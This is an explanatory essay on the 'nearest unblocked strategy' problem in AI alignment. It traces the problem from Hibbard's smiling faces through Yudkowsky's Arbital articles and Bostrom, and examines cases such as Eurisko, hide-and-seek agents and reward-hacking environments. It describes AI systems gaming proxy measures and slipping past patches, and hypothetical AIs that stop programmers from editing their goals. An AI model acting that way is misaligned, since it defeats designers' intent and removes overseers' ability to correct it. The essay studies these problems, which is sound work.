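# The nearest unblocked strategy: origins, related concepts and their assumptions

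## Background: how the problem was first stated, 2001 to 2017

The nearest unblocked strategy is a predicted problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. When designers forbid one bad behaviour, the system tends to move to a similar behaviour that the ban does not cover. Similarly, when a school bans phones in lessons, pupils who want to chat message each other on their laptops, and when the school bans messaging too, they chat in the comment box of a shared document.

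Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, named the problem in the mid-2010s on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles that no longer operates. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* also makes the comparison with people. When a law stops a profitable practice, those who profited from it very often end up doing something similar that stays just within the letter of the law. Yudkowsky concedes that law-abiding humans "make poor analogies for mathematical algorithms", and he bases his prediction about machines on an account of how an ideal agent chooses between plans.

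### The vocabulary of the argument

That account comes from decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. A policy is a course of action. Its expected utility is the average of the numbers that its possible outcomes carry, each weighted by its probability:

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

Here π is the policy, o is a possible outcome, P(o | π) is the probability of o if the agent follows π, and U is the utility function. Suppose one policy has a 90 per cent chance of an outcome with utility 10 and otherwise leads to an outcome with utility 0, while another leads to an outcome with utility 8 for certain. Their expected utilities are 9 and 8, so an expected-utility maximizer chooses the first policy. The maximizer can choose only from its policy space, the set of courses of action it can find and carry out at the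 time. More knowledge or computing power makes that set larger.

In his one-line summary of utility functions in Arbital's index of articles, Yudkowsky described scoring outcomes consistently as "the only coherent way of wanting things".

People can rarely express what they want from an AI system, often written V for value, in a form that a machine can score. Designers therefore give the system a proxy, a measure U that they hope will track V. Goodhart's law, the warning that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, applies to these proxies. If the designers notice that the proxy favours something bad, they can add a penalty term, which subtracts utility from any event in a category they describe. In Arbital's running example, the programmers subtract 100 "utilons", or units of utility, whenever the AI administers heroin to humans. A penalty term is one kind of patch. Other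 kinds include rules and further training aimed at a particular misbehaviour.

Three general claims about goals also support the argument. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone does not give a machine good goals. In Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an article on why the best-scoring solution to a problem is often strange, Yudkowsky makes this an explicit premise, stating that most utility functions do not account for their programmers' intentions unless someone builds that in. Complexity of value is the claim that what people want has no short description. If it had one, Yudkowsky points out, programmers could write it down in full, and the highest-scoring strategy would be the one people wanted. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means serve many different goals. An AI that makes diamonds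 and an AI that makes paperclips would both do better by improving themselves and staying switched on, and both would have a reason to prevent their programmers from editing their goals.

These terms all describe an ideal chooser, but current AI systems are produced by training. A neural network computes its output from a very large set of adjustable numbers, and gradient descent changes those numbers in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces a measured error. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of action that led to reward more likely. Training uses the reward to adjust the network, but the finished network may or may not contain anything that works like a utility function. Most of the early texts on the problem are written as though it does.

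### Hibbard's smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, supplied the example that later authors kept returning to. In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001) he rejected constraining intelligent machines by laws and proposed giving them emotions instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then build this learned recognition into more powerful machines as innate values. Human happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour, and unhappiness would discourage it.

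Yudkowsky objected that the machine would produce something other than happiness. In his retelling on Arbital, a powerful system with the goal of making humans smile would fill the future light cone (every region that a signal leaving Earth could ever reach) with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the system has an amount of matter M and each face uses an amount m, it can make M/m faces, so it makes the most faces when m is as small as its definition of a face permits. A living person uses far more matter per smile. The system need not be malicious to do this. Nobody had thought to constrain the size of the faces, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has observed that optimization tends to push unconstrained variables to extremes.

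Yudkowsky's summary is undated and comes from one party to the dispute. It also narrows Hibbard's proposal, which was for machines to learn from voices and posture as well as faces. Extra signals make a proxy harder to satisfy through a shortcut, but it is still a proxy.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard went on arguing for years. In a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky compared Hibbard's proposal to an old story, probably a legend, about a neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The network did well on photographs its builders had held back for testing, but failed when the army tried it. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to tell cloud from sunshine. Hibbard had already answered an earlier version of the chapter in his *Reply to AI Risk* (2006). He wrote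 that such a powerful machine would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do, and that Yudkowsky had no good reason to assume an implementation so poor that molecular pictures could fool it.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about which concept a machine would learn from its training examples, and accuracy on those examples does not settle the question. The photographs contain no molecular faces, so "a happy person" and "anything with the shape of a smile" fit them equally well. A machine that learned the second concept could still distinguish its creations from people. Hibbard expected a capable learner to arrive at the first concept, while Yudkowsky saw no reason to count on that. Hibbard's answer deserves more credit than it usually gets, since it is odd to imagine a machine that can rearrange matter across galaxies but cannot tell a person from a drawing. Neither had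 experimental evidence, because the systems they were arguing about did not exist.

### A wish with exceptions

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay Yudkowsky published on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2007, comes much closer to the later idea. It describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that resets the world until a specified result occurs. The device can therefore make improbable things happen without being intelligent. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. Because the Pump does not understand English, the user identifies her from a photograph and asks for her distance from the centre of the building to increase. The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her body far from the centre.

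The Pump has a safeguard called the Emergency Regret Button, and every wish automatically carries a very heavy penalty on futures in which the user presses it. The designers presumably reasoned that a user who never presses the button is satisfied. However, the penalty also doesn't apply if the user dies before pressing the button, and in the story a burning beam falls on the user before they can reach it. This example of a blocked outcome with an unblocked neighbour predates the start of work on Arbital by more than seven years.

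Yudkowsky then tries putting the wish into words. The device should move the mother outside the building, but without exploding it, without making the walls crumble so that the building no longer has an inside, and without waiting until the fire has burned out and a rescue worker carries out her body. He calls such exceptions patches, and he sees no limit to how many the wish would need. He argues that this is because the user judges every outcome by a whole set of human values but has given the device only some of them. He concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains them all.

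The Outcome Pump works more like a random draw from the futures that satisfy the wish, weighted by their probability, than like an expected-utility maximizer searching for the best-scoring future. The essay therefore argues that an unstated value can be lost even when nothing is being maximized. It does not address the effect of increasing capability, because the Pump's power does not grow during the story.

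Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) presented the underlying thesis in academic form and returned to the exchange with Hibbard. It added the argument that people underestimate the difficulty because human planners search only the part of the space of actions that already has positive value. A person who runs into a fire to save a parent never considers blowing up the gas main to get the parent out, and so doesn't notice having ruled it out. Such exceptions feel too obvious to state, so the same person omits them when writing instructions for a machine that searches differently.

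### Perverse instantiation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, brought these worries to a much wider readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). He called it "perverse instantiation" when a superintelligent system satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. His first example again involves smiles. A system told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers rule out direct interference with facial muscles, the system stimulates the part of the motor cortex that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

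In the step from muscles to motor cortex, one method is banned and the machine shifts to the closest method outside the ban, with the same bad result. Yudkowsky would soon describe this pattern under a separate name, but Bostrom does not isolate it and treats the case as another illustration of a badly chosen goal. He also answers the objection that such an intelligent machine would know what its makers meant. He replies that it might well know, but that its goal is to make people happy as the code defines happiness, and nothing in the code refers to what the programmers meant. This reply applies the orthogonality thesis to a single case, so a reader who doubts the thesis has no reason to accept the reply.

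On Arbital, Yudkowsky later classed his own concept of edge instantiation as a special case of "unforeseen maximization", which he in turn classed as a special case of Bostrom's perverse instantiation. His article describes how people would propose a utility function for advanced AI, somebody would describe the disaster it would cause, and the proposers would add a clause against that disaster or say that of course they would have included one. Others denied that a machine could misread its instructions so badly. Bostrom's reply addresses this denial. Yudkowsky needed a different argument for the people who kept adding clauses, and he wrote it up on Arbital, which he was then helping to design.

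### The Arbital project

Arbital was a for-profit start-up, separate from MIRI. The main source for its history is *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018), written by the programmer who built Arbital. Andreev published it on 30 January 2018 on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. He warns that his dates are fuzzy, although Yudkowsky and two former colleagues reviewed the text.

According to *Arbital postmortem*, Yudkowsky pitched the idea for Arbital to Alexei Andreev around the summer of 2014. Andreev looked up earlier attempts to organise knowledge in software, found that practically all had failed, and said no. He changed his mind in early January 2015. Yudkowsky supplied the vision and the design, and Andreev wrote the code. They hoped to build a successor to Wikipedia in which each page would explain one concept and the software would assemble a sequence of pages to suit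 what each reader already knew. They planned to add debate, ratings and a reputation system later. In late 2015 Yudkowsky wrote 55 pages explaining how the project differed from everything before it.

Arbital's founders most wanted to explain AI safety, but they feared that a site full of AI safety articles, most of them by Yudkowsky, would never win general acceptance. From about April 2016 they concentrated on mathematics, and by August 2016 the site's about page (Arbital, 2015) carried the tagline "the place for crowdsourced, intuitive math explanations".

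Andreev opened a private beta of the site to MIRI, its first audience, at the end of 2015, but many months passed before anyone there besides Yudkowsky began to use it. The company raised $300,000 in August 2016 from about nine investors, most of whom, Andreev writes, invested because of Yudkowsky. At its height the site had about a dozen regular writers and between 50 and 200 readers a day, most of them redirected from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem. The team then turned from explanation to discussion. In December 2016, *Arbital as single conversational locus* (alexei and Eric B, 2016) proposed the site as a new home for the conversations that LessWrong, then in decline, no longer kept in one place. The move to discussion did not work either. Andreev burned out early in 2017, his colleagues Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar left, and he spent the rest of the year on a second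 version that he never released. When he wrote his account, he was closing the company and handing its software and intellectual property to MIRI.

A small group wrote the alignment articles. Ruby and RobertM (2025), in *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, name Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano among the writers. Arbital's index credits Yudkowsky with the articles on edge instantiation and Goodhart's Curse, and Soares with the one on corrigibility, the willingness of a system to accept correction. The site also hosted Christiano's writings on AI control. None of this work was peer reviewed, and parts of it are visibly unfinished. Several headings in the edge instantiation article still end with a note to insert a probability bar. The articles are best read as working notes by people who knew each other's positions well, which explains why they are candid and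 take many premises for granted.

By the 2020s, nobody could register or log in to Arbital, and its pages loaded slowly or not at all. In February 2025, RobertM, jimrandomh, Ben Pace and colleagues (2025) announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that the LessWrong team had worked with MIRI to move the public content to LessWrong. They estimated that Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words for Arbital, and they listed the nearest unblocked strategy among the best pages to read first.

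### Dating the pages

| Date | Event | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Hibbard proposes machines that learn to value human happiness | Publication |
| November 2007 | Yudkowsky publishes *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* | Publication |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* and names perverse instantiation | Publication |
| January 2015 | Andreev and Yudkowsky start work on Arbital | Andreev's memory |
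| 30 March 2015 | Andreev creates the site's page about itself | Time stamp in the page data |
| About 2015 to 2017 | Yudkowsky writes "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor", later "Nearest unblocked strategy" | Estimate by Ruby and RobertM for the site's articles as a whole |
| 2017 | Work on Arbital ends | Andreev's memory; LessWrong team |
| 20 February 2025 | The LessWrong team announces the move | Post date |

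The row for the concept itself has the least precise date. Neither Arbital's mirrored copy of the article nor the version LessWrong now hosts shows when it was written. Arbital did not exist before January 2015, so the article can't have been published there earlier, though Yudkowsky could have drafted it before then. He cites no previous talk, comment or paper for the phrase, and whether he had already used it elsewhere is an open question. The stories of the regret button and the motor cortex show only that the idea is older than the site.

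The order in which the two names appeared is clearer than their dates. The article's revision text on LessWrong includes an earlier version titled "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor". In that version, a programmer tries to exclude a class of solutions with a penalty or prohibition, but fails because the next solution is technically outside the class and still shares the features that made the first one bad. Yudkowsky adds that the agent has no hidden preference for those features. Blocking its top-ranked options has only moved the next one up. The later version instead uses a decision criterion, a best option X, and a penalty term P that the option most similar to X does not trigger.

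The earlier version also draws on the 2007 essay. Its example is a "neutral genie", which follows the English definitions of the words in its goal, otherwise approximately maximizes expected utility, and neither loves nor hates the person giving it orders. The programmer asks this genie for human happiness, sees it developing a plan to administer heroin, and hastily adds the penalty of 100 utilons. The final version replaces the genie with an AI but keeps the heroin and the size of the penalty.

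Other pages also show the change of name. LessWrong's revision text for the article on patch resistance (the tendency of a problem to come back after simple fixes) includes an edit that replaces the link "NearestUnblockedNeighbor" with the new name. The edge instantiation article uses both names. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post that also appeared on the Intelligent Agents Forum, uses only the new one, which it shortens to NUS. Yudkowsky gives no reason for the change, but it may have had something to do with "nearest neighbour" already being the name of a standard classification method in statistics.

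In the comments beneath the Arbital article, Christiano objects that the problem is an argument against one particular approach, building an AI around an explicit goal, which reasonable researchers would avoid anyway. Yudkowsky answers that advanced systems of any useful kind will probably end up maximizing something. He then promises to edit the article to say that the problem, which he calls by its old name, "Nearest Neighbor", comes from agents that choose actions by their consequences in a domain too rich for anyone to write human values into the system exactly. The finished article lists similar preconditions, probably because of Christiano's objection.

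## The nearest unblocked strategy argument, step by step

### The happiness example

Yudkowsky's main example on Arbital is an AI whose utility function scores human brain states by how happy they are. He assumes the programmers have been lucky in several ways. The AI has the goal they intended, and it doesn't simply build the smallest brains that can feel happy. The programmers can see its plans before it acts on them. It doesn't deceive them, and it can't yet stop them from editing its utility function, though nearly any goal would give it a reason to try.

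At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are encouraged and give it more computing power. As it learns more about the world, its policy space expands to include giving people heroin, and it starts planning to do so. The programmers add their penalty of 100 utilons, and then have to keep adding more penalties.

| What the programmers penalize | What the AI plans next |
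|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Giving people cocaine |
| The AI giving people any drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs | Researching a new happiness drug that is not on the list |
| The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug | Building a separate system to administer heroin |
| Any machine forcibly giving people heroin | Paying humans to administer it |
| Anyone giving people happiness-producing drugs against their will | Advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily |
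| AIs persuading humans to use drugs | Taking out the garbage again and, much later, altering brains to flood themselves with their own opiates |

By the time the AI finds the last of these plans, it is capable enough to prevent further editing, so the programmers cannot add a seventh patch. A patch can also cover too much. The programmers had to word the fifth one so that the AI would not try to close psychiatric hospitals, or at least the nicer parts of them.

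Each new plan changes only one part of an earlier plan. Cocaine replaces heroin, paid humans administer the drug instead of the AI, and advertising is used to get people's consent instead of forcing them. The final plan needs no outside drug because the brain makes its own. All of these plans produce a great deal of happiness as the utility function measures it, and none of the patches changed that measure.

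The AI's growing intelligence explains only some of the steps. Yudkowsky has the AI become slightly smarter before it thinks of cocaine and of the new drug, and smarter again before it thinks of altering brains. He mentions no such growth before the separate system, the paid humans or the advertising. Those plans were presumably already available and scored a little below the plan the programmers had just blocked. Programmers who test a patch on the day they write it would catch such a substitute but miss one that the AI cannot think of yet.

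### The argument in symbols

Yudkowsky also states the argument in general form. In round i, the AI has a utility function Uᵢ, and its best attainable option is Xᵢ, which the programmers find undesirable. They devise a penalty Pᵢ and so produce a new utility function:

Uᵢ₊₁(x) = Uᵢ(x) − Pᵢ(x)

Here x is any option, and Pᵢ(x) is a positive number if x falls in the penalized category and zero if it doesn't. The AI's best option is now Xᵢ*, which seems acceptable. The policy space then expands, and the best option under Uᵢ₊₁ becomes Xᵢ₊₁, which is very similar to Xᵢ but differs just enough to escape Pᵢ. The programmers need another penalty, Pᵢ₊₁, and the process repeats.

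The invented scores below follow one round. The AI starts with six options and later discovers two more.

| Option | Score before the penalty | Score after a penalty of 100 on heroin | Score after the policy space grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Organise files | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Take out the garbage | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tell jokes | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Introduce lonely people to each other | 20 | 20 | 20 |
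| Give people heroin | 90 | −10 | −10 |
| Treat chronic pain | Not yet found | Not yet found | 40 |
| Give people cocaine | Not yet found | Not yet found | 85 |
| Best option | Heroin | Introductions | Cocaine |

The penalty does everything the programmers specified. Heroin drops from first place to last, and any penalty above 70 would have removed it from first place. Even a penalty of a million would not change the last column, because cocaine is outside the penalized category.

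The condition for the problem to recur follows from the table. Let A be the set of options within the AI's reach that people would accept, and let B be the set of bad options within its reach that no penalty covers. Assume that the penalties are large enough to rule out everything they cover, and that they cover nothing in A. Leaving ties aside, the AI then picks a bad option exactly when

max U(b) for b in B > max U(a) for a in A

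In words, some reachable bad option outside the penalties must outscore the best acceptable behaviour.

More intelligence does not guarantee this. Adding options to a set never lowers its maximum, so as the policy space grows, each side of the inequality either rises or stays the same. In the table, the best acceptable score rises from 20 to 40 when the AI learns to treat chronic pain. If cocaine had scored 35, the AI would have treated chronic pain, even though cocaine was a bad option that was available and carried no penalty.

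The argument is strongest when the original bad option scored far above the best acceptable one. Heroin scored 70 points higher, so a substitute could produce much less happiness than heroin and still rank first. If the gap had been 2 points, most substitutes would have scored below the best acceptable option. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss margins, but the margin in his example is very large, since almost nothing a helpful assistant does for people could come close to heroin on a measure of momentary happiness.

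Sometimes one fix is enough. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of mostly first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes one from a programmer named Whidden, who trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, Whidden rewarded the agent whenever the screen differed by more than a set threshold from every stored screen. The agent left the first building and stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and wandering characters kept producing screens that counted as new. After Whidden raised the threshold, the agent left to explore the rest of the map.

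That fix worked because it changed the measure itself. Raising the threshold removed the reward for all the animations at once, so no similar trick would still earn the agent a reward. If the designers had only penalized standing beside the flowers, the agent could still have gotten reward from the water. Dharna and colleagues add that the cause was unusually obvious here, and that designers will find such causes harder to identify in more complicated problems.

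### What has to be true of the system and its surroundings

Yudkowsky argues that recurrence is foreseeable under three preconditions. The first is that the AI chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which the reason for picking X is also a reason for picking something similar. For example, if heroin is attractive because it leads to happiness, cocaine may be attractive for the same reason. Christiano doubts that sensible designers would build a system that meets this precondition.

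The search does not have to be good. Yudkowsky imagines a very early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid this, the program may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. But if a programmer had written that one queen move directly into the code, deleting the line would stop the behavior, because no criterion would remain to select another move.

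The search must also take place in a rich domain, where the options around X are too complicated for people to be sure they have described them all. The Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* defines richness relative to human intelligence. A domain is rich to the extent that people cannot search all of its best strategies and cannot use what they know of its workings to rule out particular events with confidence.

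Tic-tac-toe is Yudkowsky's example of a domain that isn't rich. If a player's utility function penalizes taking the centre square, the designer can check the other eight squares and confirm that the definition of "centre" hasn't missed any that are almost equivalent to it. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, each corner on three and each remaining square on two.

Even this holds only for what Yudkowsky calls the logical version of the game. His *Logical game* describes a thought experiment in which the universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules of the game are the laws of physics. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some ways to win a real game of chess, including annoying the opponent, bribing them with candy, drugging them, and switching the pieces when they look away. All of these would remain available even if a designer had ruled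 out every unwanted move on the board.

The more bad options the penalties don't cover, the more likely it is that at least one outscores the best acceptable behaviour. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. With n such options, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent for 5 options and over 99 per cent for 500. Assuming independence tends to overstate this chance, since substitutes for the same plan tend to work or fail together, as Whidden's animations did. Still, a designer who can list five neighbouring options is in a much better position than one who faces an unknown number.

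The last precondition is that the AI lacks what Yudkowsky calls an absolute identification of value for the domain. Chess programs have one, because their programmers can state exactly which final positions count as a win, even though no human player can say for certain which moves are winning. The programmers therefore don't need to keep adding patches to define good play, and a program that finds a bizarre way to reach checkmate has still done what they wanted.

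*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a modern case of the same kind. It presents a test environment for studying reward hacking, which means earning reward by a route the designers did not intend. In this environment, a language model can collect the reward without solving the problem only by tampering with a file. A program that compares the files before and after will catch every instance, whichever file the model edits. The designers can therefore penalize the whole category without leaving any nearby strategy outside it, but few of the things people care about have a test like this.

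Yudkowsky explains why with the word "poisonous". People think of it as a single idea, but poisonous substances make up a very irregular region of all possible molecules, which the word compresses onto a single scale. He suspects that the instruction "do X, but not in some weird, worthless way" feels simple for the same reason. It would be simple for a machine that already had the full human concept of worthless. Any other machine would have to learn the concept from definitions or labelled examples, and he expects a set of examples that people can actually produce to leave many of the concept's dimensions unspecified.

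Yudkowsky's preconditions make the left side of the inequality large. The search gives similar options similar scores, the rich domain supplies many of them, and the utility function lacks a definition of value, so it doesn't penalise them. The preconditions imply nothing about the right side, the score of the best acceptable behaviour. If an acceptable option satisfies the proxy almost as well as anything can, the AI may behave well even when all the preconditions hold.

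### Does the next strategy have to be near?

The word "nearest" in the problem's name is a prediction that the AI will respond to a ban by choosing an option similar to the blocked one. A maximizer chooses the remaining option with the highest score, regardless of resemblance, so its new choice will resemble the old one only if similar options have similar scores.

This can be put exactly. Let d(x, X) be the distance between an option x and the blocked option X, on some scale of dissimilarity, and suppose that scores change by at most L for each unit of distance:

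|U(x) − U(X)| ≤ L × d(x, X)

If the ban covers everything within distance r of X, an option just outside it scores at least U(X) − L × r. If X scores 90 and L is 10, that option is guaranteed at least 85 points after a narrow ban with r = 0.5, but only 50 after a broad ban with r = 4. An unrelated option that scores 88 might therefore beat it in either case, and more easily after the broad ban. Smoothness ensures that a near neighbour of X scores well, but the neighbour ranks first only if no option further away scores higher.

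Many scores are not smooth. A thief trying to open a safe gains nothing from a combination that is one digit off. If the owner changes the combination, the thief's next-best plan may be to drill the safe or bribe someone.

The argument also depends on how one measures distance. Heroin and cocaine are close together as illegal drugs, but they act on the brain in different ways. Altering a brain to release its own opiates looks nothing like injecting heroin, but its effect is closer to heroin's than cocaine's is. The options in Yudkowsky's sequence are close together if nearness means producing the same result by similar means, but further apart if it means looking alike to the person who writes the ban.

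Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable walls, boxes and ramps. In early versions the space had no boundary, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers then put walls around the space and added a penalty for leaving it. After a long run of legitimate strategies, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes by exploiting the way the simulator applied force to them. The hiders learned to push ramps through the outer walls so that the seekers could not use them. All three tricks relied on flaws in the simulated world, but riding a box is not the strategy nearest to running away.

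Another sequence in the same collection is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second trick may not have been a response to a patch. Agents in the game StarCraft II let damaged enemies regenerate their shields so that they could earn reward for damaging them again. Agents in the same game also learned to leave the area where they had control, after which the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues present the second trick as following the researchers' fix for the first. However, Jakob Foerster, whose recollection they print, places it in the first experiments, which did not use the kind of reward that the shield trick exploited.

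A bad option that is nothing like the blocked one does just as much harm as a similar one, and it is harder to anticipate because testers who have just banned something will naturally look for variations on it.

### Laws and loopholes

Yudkowsky offers his comparison with human law-abiders as evidence that the pattern is real, and on Arbital he limits it to people who expect no legal or social penalty for ignoring the spirit of the law. He doesn't name a case, but drug law provides one close to his example. In April 2010 the British government banned mephedrone, a stimulant that had been sold openly, along with a family of related chemicals. Sellers were soon advertising naphyrone, a similar stimulant whose molecule fell just outside the definition of that family, and the government banned it in July.

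Markets of this kind satisfy the preconditions well. Sellers are looking for anything that produces the same effect for the same customers, there are an enormous number of molecules to try, and the law has no exact definition of a harmful drug. It is harder to know how typical these markets are. People write about loopholes more than about bans that worked, so Yudkowsky's "very often" is hard to check. A fair estimate would need a list of bans compiled without knowing how each one turned out.

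### Eurisko

In an early case, a program did much of the searching. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built Eurisko to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. He tried it on subjects including Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program won the game's national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules.

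The domain was rich. The rules filled more than a hundred pages, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships. Each ship had about 50 parameters with roughly 10 possible values each, so even a single ship had around 10⁵⁰ possible designs. Eurisko simulated a battle between two fleets, compared the winner with the loser, wrote rules that would have favoured the winner's design, and used them to generate new fleets. Every morning Lenat read the night's results, removed rules he thought were mistaken, and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and the program about 40%.

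Lenat had started Eurisko with a fleet of about twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun, and most of the human entrants brought similar fleets. The winning fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also had one tiny, unarmed ship that was too agile for any reasonable enemy to hit. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the front line alone while the rest withdrew for repairs, and then the battle could begin again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

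The organisers then patched the game by prohibiting the repair of damaged ships, which made the unhittable ship almost useless. In a companion paper, Lenat describes two more rule changes. The first banned fighters with just enough equipment to launch themselves without a carrier, a design that Eurisko's approach had led to. Its approach had also led to using warships as fuel tenders, the supply ships that each fleet had to keep in the rear. These warships could swap places with damaged ships at the front, so the organisers made the swap slower.

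Lenat wrote that the changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". One new trick was to have a damaged ship fire on itself and sink, so that it would not reduce the whole fleet's agility. George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the 1982 event. Lenat told him that a week would not have been long enough in the first year. But by 1982, Eurisko had rules of thumb general enough to carry over, including one that favoured designs that were almost but not quite extreme.

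Eurisko's 1982 fleet only partly fits the word "nearest". The self-sinking ship and the quick swap both kept damaged ships from weighing down the fleet, so one is a fairly close substitute for the other. Neither fleet had large weapons. But most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour, nearly the opposite of the slow, heavily armoured ships of 1981. A rule-maker looking only for variations on the 1981 design would have missed them.

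The case also differs from Yudkowsky's model in that the patches themselves created some of the loopholes of 1982. In the model, a penalty only lowers the score of the options it covers, and new problems come from a larger policy space. The tournament's new rules also changed the value of designs they did not forbid. For example, they made large weapons much cheaper, though Eurisko still didn't use them.

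Eurisko's goal was not flawed from Lenat's point of view either, since he wanted to win and it designed fleets that won. The organisers wanted sensible-looking fleets, but their rules failed to express this. Eurisko is thus good evidence that a search in a rich domain can get around a round of patches, but weaker evidence about an AI whose own designers have given it the wrong measure. The case also involves only one round of patching, and Lenat estimated that he did more than half of the work himself. Outsiders could not easily check that estimate, because Lenat had not released the program's source code when *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* proposed reproducing the victory by other means.

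Lenat told Johnson that the organisers said they would discontinue the tournament if he entered and won a third time in 1983, and he did not enter.

### Whitelisting and its price

Yudkowsky concludes that designers should stop listing what is forbidden and instead have an AI search only among strategies and ways of fulfilling its goal that people have actively approved. Such a whitelist excludes options nobody has thought of, which a blacklist would allow. British drug law moved some way in this direction with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which outlawed the supply of any psychoactive substance except for listed exemptions such as alcohol, nicotine and caffeine.

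A list of individually approved actions would be too short to be useful, so the AI must learn what the approved examples have in common. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses numbers to illustrate the difficulty. In its example, 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simplest category that fits is "all odd numbers", which also includes −1 and astronomically large numbers. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits just as well and includes far fewer numbers, and "all prime numbers between 3 and 19" includes fewer still. A category that contains only the four approved numbers is the safest, but it can't be used to find a fifth.

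A conservative concept is simple but admits as little as possible. The article applies the idea to an AI that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. If the AI learns only what separates the two groups, it has no reason to avoid poison unless one of the other things was poisoned. If the designers add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, the AI may still not avoid ricin, and if they add ricin, it may not avoid radioactive iodine. The heroin example follows the same pattern, with penalties instead of training examples. A conservative learner would stay close to the five good burritos, none of which was poisonous, so the designers wouldn't have to think of each poison.

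The same approach applies to plans. A conservative planner would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, as people usually do, rather than by building a nanomachine to assemble it. If the unusual plan seemed much better in other respects, the AI could flag the unusual step and ask the user to approve it. The user then has to understand the step well enough to judge it, which becomes harder as plans become cleverer.

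The most obvious drawback is the loss of good options. An AI that could choose only from the first five harmless options in the table of scores would never give anyone cocaine, but it would also never treat chronic pain, and it would keep introducing lonely people to each other for a score of 20 when an acceptable option worth 40 was available. Designers can loosen the boundary to admit more good options, but this also admits more bad ones. In the comments on the Arbital article, one reader asks whether a conservative concept is just a simple classifier that avoids false positives. Yudkowsky answers that every classifier is meant to avoid them, and that the special difficulty is that the training examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about, so the AI has to stay very close to the approved cases. A later commenter points to the ordinary trade-off between false positives and false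 negatives, and asks whether existing methods for training cautious classifiers would find conservative concepts anyway.

In another comment on Arbital, the writer questions whether the idea needs separate work. The writer argues that if people have a procedure that can identify a real burrito given enough time, then an AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can already earn high reward by making things that clearly qualify. The writer feels hopeless about the approach if people have no such procedure and are relying on the AI to extend the concept as they intended.

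A powerful search may also find a way around a whitelist. Yudkowsky hopes that conservatism is simple enough to have no loopholes, but he concedes that a conservative concept might still contain some dangerous instances, and that strong optimization could pick them out. His own example, a conservative AI with the goal of producing smiles, includes such an instance. The AI would use only methods resembling those that already produce smiles. He writes that it would not invent new drugs, but it might administer existing ones, such as heroin.

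## Edge instantiation: why the best-scoring solution is often extreme

In the happiness example, the AI's highest-scoring plan is already bad before the programmers ban anything. Yudkowsky explained such cases by edge instantiation, the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be an extreme one that people would not recognize as what they meant. He proposed this hypothesis in an Arbital article that he last edited in March 2016. He claimed that the problem is real and important and that most simple fixes don't solve it, but not that it is unsolvable.

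Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" covers any unintended way of satisfying a stated goal. An unforeseen maximum is a narrower idea. Designers choose a proxy U for their true goal V because the best option they can think of under U is also good under V. The AI searches a larger set of options and finds one that scores higher under U but is bad under V.

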